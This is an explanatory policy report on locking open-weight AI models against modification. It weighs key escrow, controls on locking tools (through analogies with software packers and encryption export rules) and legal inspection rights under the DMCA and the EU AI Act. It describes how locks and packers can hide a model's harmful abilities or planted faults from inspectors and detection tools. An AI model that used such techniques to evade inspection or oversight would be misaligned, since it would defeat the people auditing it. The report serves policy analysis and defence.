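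A separate EU proposal, often called Chat Control, concerns scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), and they planned to meet again on 8 December. Opponents still objected, and by 1 December, 594 scientists and other experts had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which warns that scanning on users' devices would fundamentally undermine encryption. Scanning does not depend on escrowed keys, so this dispute is of little help in deciding who should hold the key to a model.

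Sweden's proposal is more like a law that required every locked model to have an escrowed key. SpecDef and DLR-Lock have no key, so developers using them could comply only by depositing the unlocked weights. It would be better for the law to define what inspectors must be able to do, and let developers choose between a key, a deposited copy and supervised access to the original.

### How a model key differs from a message key

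Under encryption escrow, a phone company or messaging service would have to protect the keys of millions of people, most of whom are not suspected of wrongdoing. A model has only one key, or one for each locked variant. Unlocking a model does not usually expose anyone's private messages, although a variant trained on hospital records might reveal some of those records.

The objection about deleted keys is also weaker for AI models. A messaging system can delete a key within seconds, once the message has arrived. But a developer keeps the unlocked model for as long as it wants to improve it, so escrow does not force the developer to preserve a secret it would otherwise have destroyed.

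Inspections can also be slower and more open than wiretaps. Police may need to read a kidnapper's messages within the hour, without the kidnapper knowing. An inspection can usually wait a week, which gives the custodians time to check the request and meet in one place, bringing their key shares on devices that have never been connected to the internet. The custodians can normally tell the developer and the public what they are doing. Most of the difficulties described in 1997 came from demands for speed, secrecy and worldwide coverage, which model inspections don't usually need.

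A leaked key could do more harm with a model, however, than with a messaging service. A messaging company that discovers a theft can issue new keys to protect future messages, though it cannot make the stolen messages private again. A model developer cannot change the key for copies that people have already downloaded, so a leaked key would work on them forever.

A leaked key is worth no more to an attacker than the cost of breaking the lock without it. If an expert could remove the lock for $50,000 and share the result, a leak would save attackers $50,000 and some time. If no one could break the lock at any price, protection would depend entirely on the custodians.

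### Makers who do not deposit a key

Nothing in the Clipper plan stopped criminals from using other encryption. Defenders of lawful access reply that many criminals use whatever is convenient. Martin recalls that officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew access existed. This claim has some support, since many criminal groups returned to ordinary encrypted apps after police broke up the specialised phone networks they had been using.

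That reply does not carry over well to AI. An honest messaging company would deposit its keys, and the suspects would be among its customers, whereas the suspect in the case of a harmful model is often the person who locked it. Someone who has trained a model to make fake nude images of real people will not deposit a key just because the law requires it. Escrow would still help if that person had used a stolen key to modify an honest developer's model, provided the developer's key also opened the modified version.

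Platforms and buyers could pressure makers who do not comply. A site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host a locked model unless a recognised custodian confirmed that it had tested the key. The site would first have to detect the lock. DLR-Lock's chains of thin layers and SpecDef's enormous numbers are easy to see in the model file, but a maker might disguise a lock better. A short fine-tuning trial could catch some disguised locks, and the site could save money by testing only models above a certain number of downloads.

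This would make locked harmful models harder to find but would not remove them. When Civitai banned models of real people, its users moved thousands of them to another site. A maker could also upload the model unlocked, since the platform's rule applies only to locks. That would be a modest success, because researchers could examine and repair the model without a key.

Buyers are in a stronger position. Clipper failed partly because its customers had nothing to gain from escrow, whereas a bank that buys a locked coding assistant has good reason to want it inspected. Businesses already use source-code escrow for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A buyer could ask for a model's key to be deposited on the same terms, with a suspected hidden fault added to the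 conditions for release. A supplier who had planted such a fault would then have to lose the sale, risk an inspection, or deposit a false key, which the custodian's test should expose.

### Whether the benefit justifies the risk

The best argument for escrow is that somebody will eventually need to examine a locked model whose developer cannot or will not help. Companies close, lose files and conceal mistakes. If a hospital's model starts giving dangerous advice five years after release, a key held in escrow could let investigators test the model in days, without having to break the lock. Custodians can protect this key far more carefully than anyone could protect the keys to a nation's messages, because the published model has only one key and inspections are rarely urgent.

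The best argument against escrow is that it adds a permanent risk in order to inspect the developers who are already most willing to cooperate. Makers of harmful models stay outside the scheme, while honest developers have to trust several organisations to keep the key secret for as long as anyone has a copy of the model, possibly decades. A government that obtained the key could also use the unlocked model for the purposes the lock was meant to prevent. An honest developer could avoid these risks by letting inspectors work on the original model under supervision.

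Supervised access is the better choice while the developer exists and cooperates. Escrow is a useful backup for models that many people rely on, if the unlocked version would be harmful but not catastrophic. If an unlocked model could help someone kill thousands of people, the danger of a leaked key is a good reason to refuse escrow. But such a model would be unsafe to publish even without escrow, because no existing lock reliably keeps out a skilled attacker who has no key. If researchers invent one that does, getting the key from its custodians will become the easiest way to unlock a model, which will weaken the case for escrow.

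## Controlling the locking tools, and what software packers and export rules show

Someone who locks a harmful model has no reason to deposit a key, but they need tools to lock it, which governments and researchers could try to restrict. It is too late to keep today's tools from anyone with moderate skill, because the code and the methods are public. Restrictions could still make future locks harder for unskilled people to use. Past attempts to control software packers, encryption and hacking tools show how much such measures can achieve.

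### Code that anyone can download

Tamirisa and colleagues put the code for TAR on GitHub in August 2024, along with scripts that run the whole process and models they had already protected. They recommend running it on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, which anyone can rent by the hour. The code's MIT licence lets people use, change and sell it for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice. By November 2024 other GitHub users had made five public copies, so the code would still have been available if the original had been deleted.

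Sakamoto and colleagues also published their code for DLR-Lock and summarised the procedure in nine lines in their paper. SpecDef is even simpler, and a programmer could write a basic version from the published description.

Publishing a method can also help inspectors, at least with locks such as the basic version of SpecDef, which they can easily undo once they recognise it.

### What researchers could still withhold

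Withholding an easy-to-use program can matter even when the method is public, as the surge in stripped models after the release of the one-command abliteration tool suggests. Someone who invents a stronger lock could publish the method and the test results without releasing a program that locks any model automatically. The delay would last only until somebody else wrote such a program.

Withholding everything would make it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Outside researchers discovered how poorly TAR holds up partly by attacking models that its developers had published. If the developers had kept those models private, other companies might have relied on TAR to protect dangerous models. Giving the code to a few independent testers first would reduce this problem, though the developers could choose friendly testers.

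Conferences could also require researchers to publish a program that detects their lock, along with an estimate of the resources an inspector would need to remove it. This would give inspectors a starting point, though it would not stop misuse.

Licences can do less to prevent misuse. The licence for Stable Diffusion prohibited using the model to harass people or exploit children, but people still made abusive images with it. Sakamoto and colleagues observe that licences for open weights provide legal protection but no technical enforcement, and the same is true of licences for locking code. A ban on locking harmful models would mainly influence companies with something to lose in court.

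### How packers hide malware

A software packer compresses or scrambles a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original code when the program runs. Honest developers use packers to shrink files or deter copying, while criminals use them to hide malware from antivirus products, many of which look for known sequences of data.

Suppose an antivirus product recognises a virus by the sequence 10, 20, 30. A packer could add 5 to each number, giving 15, 25, 35, and attach a routine that subtracts 5 when the program starts. For the next copy it could add 7, giving 17, 27, 37. The virus does the same damage each time, but the product no longer finds the original sequence.

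Like model locks, packers make software harder to examine without changing what it does. But a packed program has to restore itself to run, so an analyst can often wait until it does and then copy it from memory. The most elaborate packers make this harder by restoring only a small piece at a time. A model locked with DLR-Lock never restores its original layers, so watching it run does not unlock it.

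### False alarms

If a security product recognises the packer, it can run the matching unpacker and scan the result. Otherwise it can run the program in an isolated environment and scan whatever appears in memory, but this takes longer, and some malware stays inactive when it detects the isolation. The option that takes the least work is to treat any packed file as suspicious.

Recognising which packer was used on a file is difficult. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) check the tools' answers by trying the corresponding unpackers. If a tool identifies a file as packed with UPX, a popular free packer, a UPX unpacker should be able to open it. The researchers warn that wrong answers can lead a product to unpack a file incorrectly and then misclassify it.

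Treating all packed files as suspicious causes false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a company's computers hold 100,000 programs, 1,000 of them malicious. Criminals have packed 800 of the malicious programs, and honest developers have packed 10% of the other 99,000, or 9,900. Security software that blocked every packed file would stop 800 malicious programs and 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. A hosting site that blocked every locked model could have the same problem if reputable developers began using locks routinely.

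Mody (2010) proposed looking at several clues together, including whether the file has a digital signature and how often its packer appears in malware compared with clean software. Mody also suggested recording which customer's copy of the packer produced the file. A security product could then block files from a customer who abused the packer without blocking everyone else's.

### The IEEE Software Taggant System

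IEEE, an engineering standards body, turned this last idea into the Software Taggant System. The name comes from the explosives industry, where manufacturers add a chemical marker so that investigators can trace an explosive after it goes off, as CIO's *IEEE to create anti-malware “packer” validation system* explained. The software version works as follows:

1. IEEE issues a certificate to each participating packer company. The certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that company.
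2. Each customer's copy of the packer gets its own certificate, linked to the company's.
3. When the customer packs a program, the packer adds a signed taggant that identifies the customer's licence.
4. A security product checks the signature and whether anyone has altered the file.
5. If the licence turns up on malware, IEEE can blacklist it, and security products can block other files packed under it without unpacking them.

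Blacklisting is attractive because it costs the attacker more than the defender. Virus Bulletin's *Economic Sanctions on Malware* (2016) makes this argument about ordinary digital signatures. A security company can block an abused signature cheaply, while the attacker has to buy or steal another one, and neither is easy to automate.

According to Kennedy and Muttik (2011), in *IEEE Software Taggant System*, the group behind the system included the makers of the packers Themida and VMProtect, as well as the security software vendors Microsoft, Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky. IEEE created the main signing key on 20 September 2012 and declared the project ready. By then the project had tested software, servers for blacklisting and timestamps, and a modified version of UPX that added taggants.

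It is unclear how many packers and security products adopted the system, because reliable public figures are lacking. It evidently did not become universal, since Zhong and colleagues still call packer identification tools essential to malware analysis in 2026. Those tools would hardly be essential if most packed files carried a taggant.

The design suggests why. Criminals could write their own packers, use an old version, or remove the marking code from UPX, whose source code is public. Honest developers had already published a lot of unmarked packed software, so security products could not block every packed file that lacked a taggant. This left those developers with little reason to start adding taggants.

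Virus Bulletin notes that Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware, have needed digital signatures since Windows Vista. This compulsory mark forced the makers of malware that runs at this level to obtain certificates, but determined attackers still got their drivers signed. The makers of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, used stolen keys.

### What a mark on locked models would need

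A mark added by the locking program would be easy to avoid, because anyone can delete the relevant lines from public code. There are also no licensed customers to identify. The publisher of the model would have to sign it instead, and the signed statement would need to contain:

- the publisher's identity, checked by an independent party;
- the locking method;
- the hashes of the published file and the unlocked original;
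- the name of someone who can give inspectors access to the original.

A hosting site could check the signature when it received the model, and programs that run models could check it again. If a publisher locked a harmful model, sites could blacklist that publisher's signature and review everything else it had signed. Each signature would also need a timestamp from an independent server, so that if a signing key were stolen, sites could still trust models signed before the theft.

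Compressed copies would complicate this because compression changes the file's hash. The person making the copy could add a second signature that refers to the first, but a site would still need to check that they had changed nothing else. Simple compression methods give the same result every time, so the site could check copies made with them by compressing the signed model and comparing the hashes.

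As with drivers, the mark would achieve little unless sites refused to host locked models without it. Disguised locks could still escape detection, as they could under an escrow rule. But few developers have published locked models yet, so a site that introduced the rule now would not have to exclude thousands of honest developers, as antivirus companies would have had to in 2012.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

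Export controls restrict what people may send across borders. Cremean (2026) notes that the American rules cover services, technology and information as well as goods. Governments could try to apply export controls to locking tools, but their use on encryption is a discouraging precedent.

Until 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. They could generally sell mass-market products abroad only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to decrypt a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using idle computers to try possible keys.

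The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Because the rules did not cover printed books, Zimmermann's supporters also published the source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

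Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, also challenged the controls under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, suing for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case.

The US government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Programmers could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the old limits mostly hurt American exporters.

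In 2015 researchers discovered FREAK, an attack that tricked some browsers and websites into using weak export-strength keys that they should have stopped accepting years earlier. A rule that allowed developers to export only weak model locks could do similar harm, because the weakly protected models would stay in circulation after the rule ended.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that current American export rules exempt software that has already been widely disseminated. This exemption would probably cover the locking code on GitHub. A control could still apply to a company that sold a secret locking program or offered to lock foreign customers' models.

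### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. The term covers software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Companies had been selling such products to repressive governments, which used them to spy on journalists and dissidents.

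The new controls covered programs for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The word "technology" alarmed security researchers because it could cover descriptions of flaws and how to exploit them, which researchers send each other to get the flaws repaired. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own product.

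The department abandoned the proposal and reopened the negotiations. In December 2017 the member countries exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022. It included a broad exception for legitimate security work and set tighter limits on sales to certain governments.

A control on model locks would need a similar exemption from the start, because researchers who test locks have to build them, break them and send locked models to colleagues abroad. Locking tools would also be hard to define because they use common techniques. DLR-Lock trains new layers to imitate old ones, which developers also do to make models smaller, and SpecDef multiplies matrices. Prohibiting companies from locking models for named criminal groups or hostile agencies would be easier, but it would not affect anyone who used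 the free code.

### Where American controls on model weights stand

The United States no longer has a general export classification for model weights. The Biden administration created one, 4E091, in January 2025. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded models with published weights, so it would not have applied to an open model, whether locked or unlocked.

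The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the classification on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The replacement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), focuses on computing power and requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries.

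Controls on computing power would not prevent locking. The threshold in the old rule was roughly 16 million times the number of operations it took to lock Qwen3-0.6B with DLR-Lock.

The government can still restrict an individual company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the government had ended the ban by 1 July but allowed only American organisations it had approved to use Mythos 5.

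Lawyers disagree about whether the order was lawful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's authority as plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay raises more doubt, because a user who prompts a hosted model receives an answer but never sees the weights. Handing over the weights would more clearly count as an export, but the exemption for widely disseminated software could protect a developer who had already published them. The order was therefore easiest to enforce against models that Anthropic could already switch off.

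A law requiring permission to publish weights would close that gap but again raise the constitutional question from the Bernstein case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels. Such a rule could require developers to disclose any lock before publishing the weights, without restricting research on locks.

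### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently had to decide what to publish about another dual-use discovery. In July 2026, Anthropic described two new attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) said that neither attack affected any system in use.

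The companies handled their next discoveries differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the government's new standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

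The dispute is over whether the research should slow down. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause it, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. It was unclear whether all the companies paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote that the National Security Agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

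Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography has become strong because researchers keep attacking it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but the history of PGP supports her point about borders.

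If other countries will make the same discoveries, secrecy only delays their access to the methods. That delay is valuable here because replacement encryption already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027.

Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and researchers who study model locks could adopt a similar deadline. Someone who invents a stronger lock could give inspectors a few months to learn to detect it before publishing the method. Advance warning helps less when someone discovers how to break a lock, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A private warning would still let the developer stop using that lock on new models.

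## Legal rights to inspect a protected system

An inspector who has neither a key nor the developer's help can try to break a model's lock, but American law may forbid it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to protect films, music and software from piracy, restricts breaking technical protections, whatever the reason. Other laws let officials examine a system whether or not its owner agrees. The European Union's AI Act gives officials this power over general-purpose AI models, and in 2025 the British government proposed a narrower scheme to test whether models can produce images of child abuse.

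### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) explains. This ban is separate from the ordinary rules on copying, and a law firm's guide, Tuckerup's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), notes that it can apply even when the person's final use of the work doesn't infringe copyright.

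The statute defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the protection, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure, such as a password check, "effectively controls access" if people normally have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

Section 1201 also bans distributing programs designed mainly to defeat either access controls or measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as the right to copy or adapt a work. Defeating a measure of the second kind yourself is legal under section 1201, though what you do next may still infringe copyright.

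Some exceptions are permanent. Police and other government investigators may circumvent protections in lawful work, and narrow exceptions cover encryption research and security testing that the computer's owner has authorised. Every three years the Copyright Office also considers temporary exemptions. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Petitioners must show that the ban itself is preventing lawful uses, or probably will within three years.

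A temporary exemption permits circumvention but not the distribution of tools for it. An exempt inspector who wrote a program to unlock a model might therefore be unable to share it, leaving other inspectors to repeat the work.

One temporary exemption, first adopted in 2015, covers good-faith security research. It lets researchers bypass the access controls on a computer program to find or fix a security flaw, if they acquired the device it runs on lawfully or have its owner's permission, and take care to avoid harming anyone. This might protect an inspector who suspected that a locked coding assistant was inserting security holes. It would be less useful to someone testing whether a locked model discriminates against job applicants, because discrimination is not a security flaw. It is also unclear whether a file of weights is a "computer program", because the law defines that as a set of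 statements or instructions, and weights are numbers that another program reads.

### The 2024 request from AI researchers

In the last round of exemptions, Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, a security company, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, supported the request and asked the Office to extend it to other harmful outputs. They worried that the security exemption would not protect this research.

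The request had support within the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of the research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, wrote afterwards that it had supported enabling the research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the NTIA favoured an exemption similar to the one for security research. The opponents included an association of app developers and the organisations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection. They argued that the request was too broad and that the researchers had not identified any access control they needed to break.

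The Register recommended refusal, and the Librarian adopted the recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). In the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register accepted that the research was important and probably would not infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle. Almost all the evidence concerned hosted services such as ChatGPT, whose owners can close a researcher's account regardless of what copyright law allows. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the decision was not a statement about the underlying policy.

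The Register considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A check for a password or other credential is an access control, but the researchers were not proposing to hack one. They opened new accounts or used a colleague's. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how quickly a user can send prompts. Researchers can stay within them by waiting longer between prompts, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how.
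- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not require a password or anything like one. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system processes a "jailbreak" prompt differently from any other.

Section 1201 had little to do with the researchers' difficulties, as one case shows. Midjourney banned a researcher who was using its image generator to reproduce copyrighted characters and film scenes. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, but still completed the project. The Register found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

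The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* called the Office's reasoning "actually good news" because it implies that common research techniques do not violate section 1201 at all. That is a fair reading, though the Office's opinion does not bind courts.

The Register also limited the opinion to hosted services, leaving out models that people run on their own computers because the petitioners had not shown that the law was hindering research on them. According to one paper in the evidence, independent researchers concentrated on Meta's open models because nobody could close their accounts for testing a downloaded copy. A lock on a downloaded model removes part of that advantage and raises the legal question of whether researchers may break it.

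### Whether unlocking a model counts as circumvention

No court has settled whether model weights are copyrighted, which matters because section 1201 protects only copyrighted works. American copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the value of each weight. A developer could reply that people chose the data, design and training method. If courts rejected that argument, section 1201 would not protect the weights, although it could still protect ordinary software published with them.

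Even if the weights are copyrighted, SpecDef and DLR-Lock do not look much like access controls, because anyone who downloads the model can read every weight and run the model without a key. The closest precedent is *Lexmark v. Static Control*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2004. Lexmark's printers checked for a code from the toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that let other companies' cartridges pass the check. The court held that the check did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software directly from its memory. An inspector could make the same argument about a locked model with readable weights.

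The argument is weaker when a model needs a secret to work properly:

| Protection | Could breaking it violate the ban on circumvention? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Unlikely, according to the Copyright Office | The Office was considering hosted models |
| SpecDef or DLR-Lock | Probably not, because the weights are readable | A court might treat the unlocked model as a separate work that the lock protects |
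| Withheld weights (AdaLoc) | Possibly, because the full model needs a key | Training replacements for the missing weights may not count as bypassing the key |
| A secret instruction (ModelLock) | Possibly, because the instruction works like a password | The weights are readable without it |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, if the inspector decrypts them without permission | Whether the weights are copyrighted |

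Because of the rule about valid credentials, an inspector who used a leaked ModelLock instruction might be safer under section 1201 than one who worked out how to do without it. The rule may not cover a leaked decryption key, because the statute specifically mentions decryption without the owner's authority. In either case, the developer might still sue for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret.

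An inspector could also fine-tune a locked model at great expense without removing the lock. The Copyright Office discussed fine-tuning briefly in 2024 and thought a claim based on it would face several obstacles. One was that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident, which suggests the training does not control access to anything. This is less convincing for a purpose-built lock, which people are unlikely to break by accident. But the Office's other reason still applies to SpecDef and DLR-Lock, because nobody needs a password or special process to reach the model.

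Publishing an unlocking tool is legally riskier than using one. Both locks make a model harder to adapt, and the right to adapt a work belongs to its copyright owner. A court could therefore decide that a lock protects that right. If it did, an inspector could lawfully use a tool to unlock a model but could not lawfully distribute the tool.

The developer's licence matters too, because unlocking a model is circumvention only if it is done without the owner's authority. If a developer publishes a locked model under a licence that lets anyone modify it, an inspector can argue that the licence permits unlocking. A developer could instead prohibit unlocking in the licence, and an inspector who ignored the prohibition might be liable for breach of contract even if section 1201 did not apply.

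These doubts alone may stop an audit. The statute's criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private gain, so a university researcher mainly risks a civil lawsuit. But a university's lawyers may refuse to approve even that risk when they have no decided case to rely on.

### The rulemaking for 2027

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review, so the security research exemption should continue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions and the disputed medical device renewal into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to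 submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Supporters' replies and neutral comments are due on 22 March 2027.

The deadline to petition for new exemptions was 24 August 2026. Researchers who run into a legal problem with a locked model after that date will probably have to wait for the following round, unless an existing exemption or one of the ten classes covers their work.

The 2024 decision shows that a petition would need evidence of research blocked by section 1201 itself. A useful example would be a researcher who knew how to decrypt a published model's weights but stopped after the developer threatened to sue under that section. An audit that a university abandoned because unlocking the model would have taken 1,000 GPU-hours would not help, since an exemption would not reduce the computing required. Researchers who study locks could start keeping records now of work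 stopped by legal threats.

Even a broad exemption would only permit inspectors to break a system's protections, without requiring the developer to provide a key, an unprotected copy or any other help.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can require that help. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop models that can do a wide range of tasks and put them on the EU market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

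Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself only if that information was insufficient to assess compliance or if the Commission is investigating a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models with comparable capabilities. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

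The Commission can request access for these evaluations through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) or other appropriate technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention locks or keys. If inspectors need to fine-tune the model and the lock prevents them, the Commission could argue that an unlocked copy is an appropriate means of access. The provider might object that handing over a copy would be disproportionate because it could leak. Letting the inspectors fine-tune the original on the provider's servers would meet that objection, and the provider would find it hard to explain why this was also inappropriate.

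The Commission may find that no unlocked original exists. A model trained with a private mask has been locked since training began, and another developer might delete its unlocked copy after publishing the locked one. In such cases the Commission could use Article 91 to ask how the developer applied the lock and what tests it ran first. Providers of models with systemic risk already have to document their adversarial testing and any adaptation of the model, so their files should contain much of this information. Requiring developers to keep the unlocked original for several years would be more useful, but the Act does not clearly do so.

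### Open-source models and people who modify them

Under the Act, providers of free and open-source models that do not pose a systemic risk need not prepare the usual technical documentation or give information to companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights under a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute the model. It is unclear whether a locked model meets this condition, because its users have permission to modify it but may be unable to afford to. The text refers to what the licence allows, which favours the developer. The Commission could respond that the exemption exists because open models let others study and improve them, and that a lock defeats this purpose. Neither interpretation has been tested in court. Losing the exemption would mean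 more paperwork for the developer, but would not force it to remove the lock.

The lighter duties also limit what the Commission can investigate, because it can evaluate compliance only with duties the provider has. For a smaller open model, those duties mostly concern copyright and training data, so the Commission may have little basis for testing whether the model has a hidden dangerous ability. It could designate the model as a systemic risk, but it would need evidence of unusual capabilities, and a lock could make that evidence harder to find.

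Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

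Few makers of harmful variants would reach even the lowest of these figures. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need more than two and a half years to perform a third of 10²³ operations. Locking adds little to the total, since DLR-Lock used about 1/5,400 of that computation to lock Qwen3-0.6B. A person could therefore fine-tune an open model for harm, lock it and publish it without becoming a provider whom the Commission could question under Article 91. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

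Articles 91 and 92 give independent researchers no rights unless the Commission appoints them. Researchers may have some rights under the EU's older Software Directive, which lets a lawful user of a computer program observe, study and test how it works, whatever the contract says. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (convert it back into something like its source code) to correct errors. This precedent could support repairing a locked model, but only if weights count as a computer program.

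### Britain's plan for testing models for child abuse imagery

British law prohibits making indecent images of children, including realistic fakes, so testing whether an image model can generate them can itself be a crime. A tester whose prompt succeeded would have produced an illegal image, and a developer checking its own safeguards faced the same problem.

In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to protect authorised testers. Ministers would authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models, and would set conditions for handling the results safely. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without a person's consent. It would make testing lawful but would not require developers to submit their models, and children's charities called for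 testing to be compulsory.

Testing a locked open-weight model by fine-tuning it could mean creating a harmful variant, so authorisation to inspect the model would have to cover adapting it as well as generating images.

The same bill, introduced in February 2025, contained a new offence aimed at models made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. It covered possessing, making, adapting or supplying such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The wording included electronic information as well as programs, which avoids the uncertainty in American law over whether weights are software.

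Locking a model would not be a defence to this offence. Prosecutors could use the model's training data, its description or the images it produced to show what it was for.

### Known companies and anonymous makers

These laws have very different effects depending on whether anyone knows who made the model.

| Law | A company that officials can identify | An anonymous maker |
|---|---|---|
| US section 1201 | Does not have to help inspectors and may be able to sue those who break its lock | Would normally have to reveal their identity to sue |
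| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Must answer the Commission's requests or risk a fine | Cannot receive a request, and usually would not count as a provider |
| UK authorised testing, as proposed | Can test its own models lawfully and let others do so | Need not consent, because testers can use a published copy |
| UK offence, as proposed | Faces prosecution if it makes or supplies a prohibited model | Faces prosecution if police identify them, as does anyone caught with the model |

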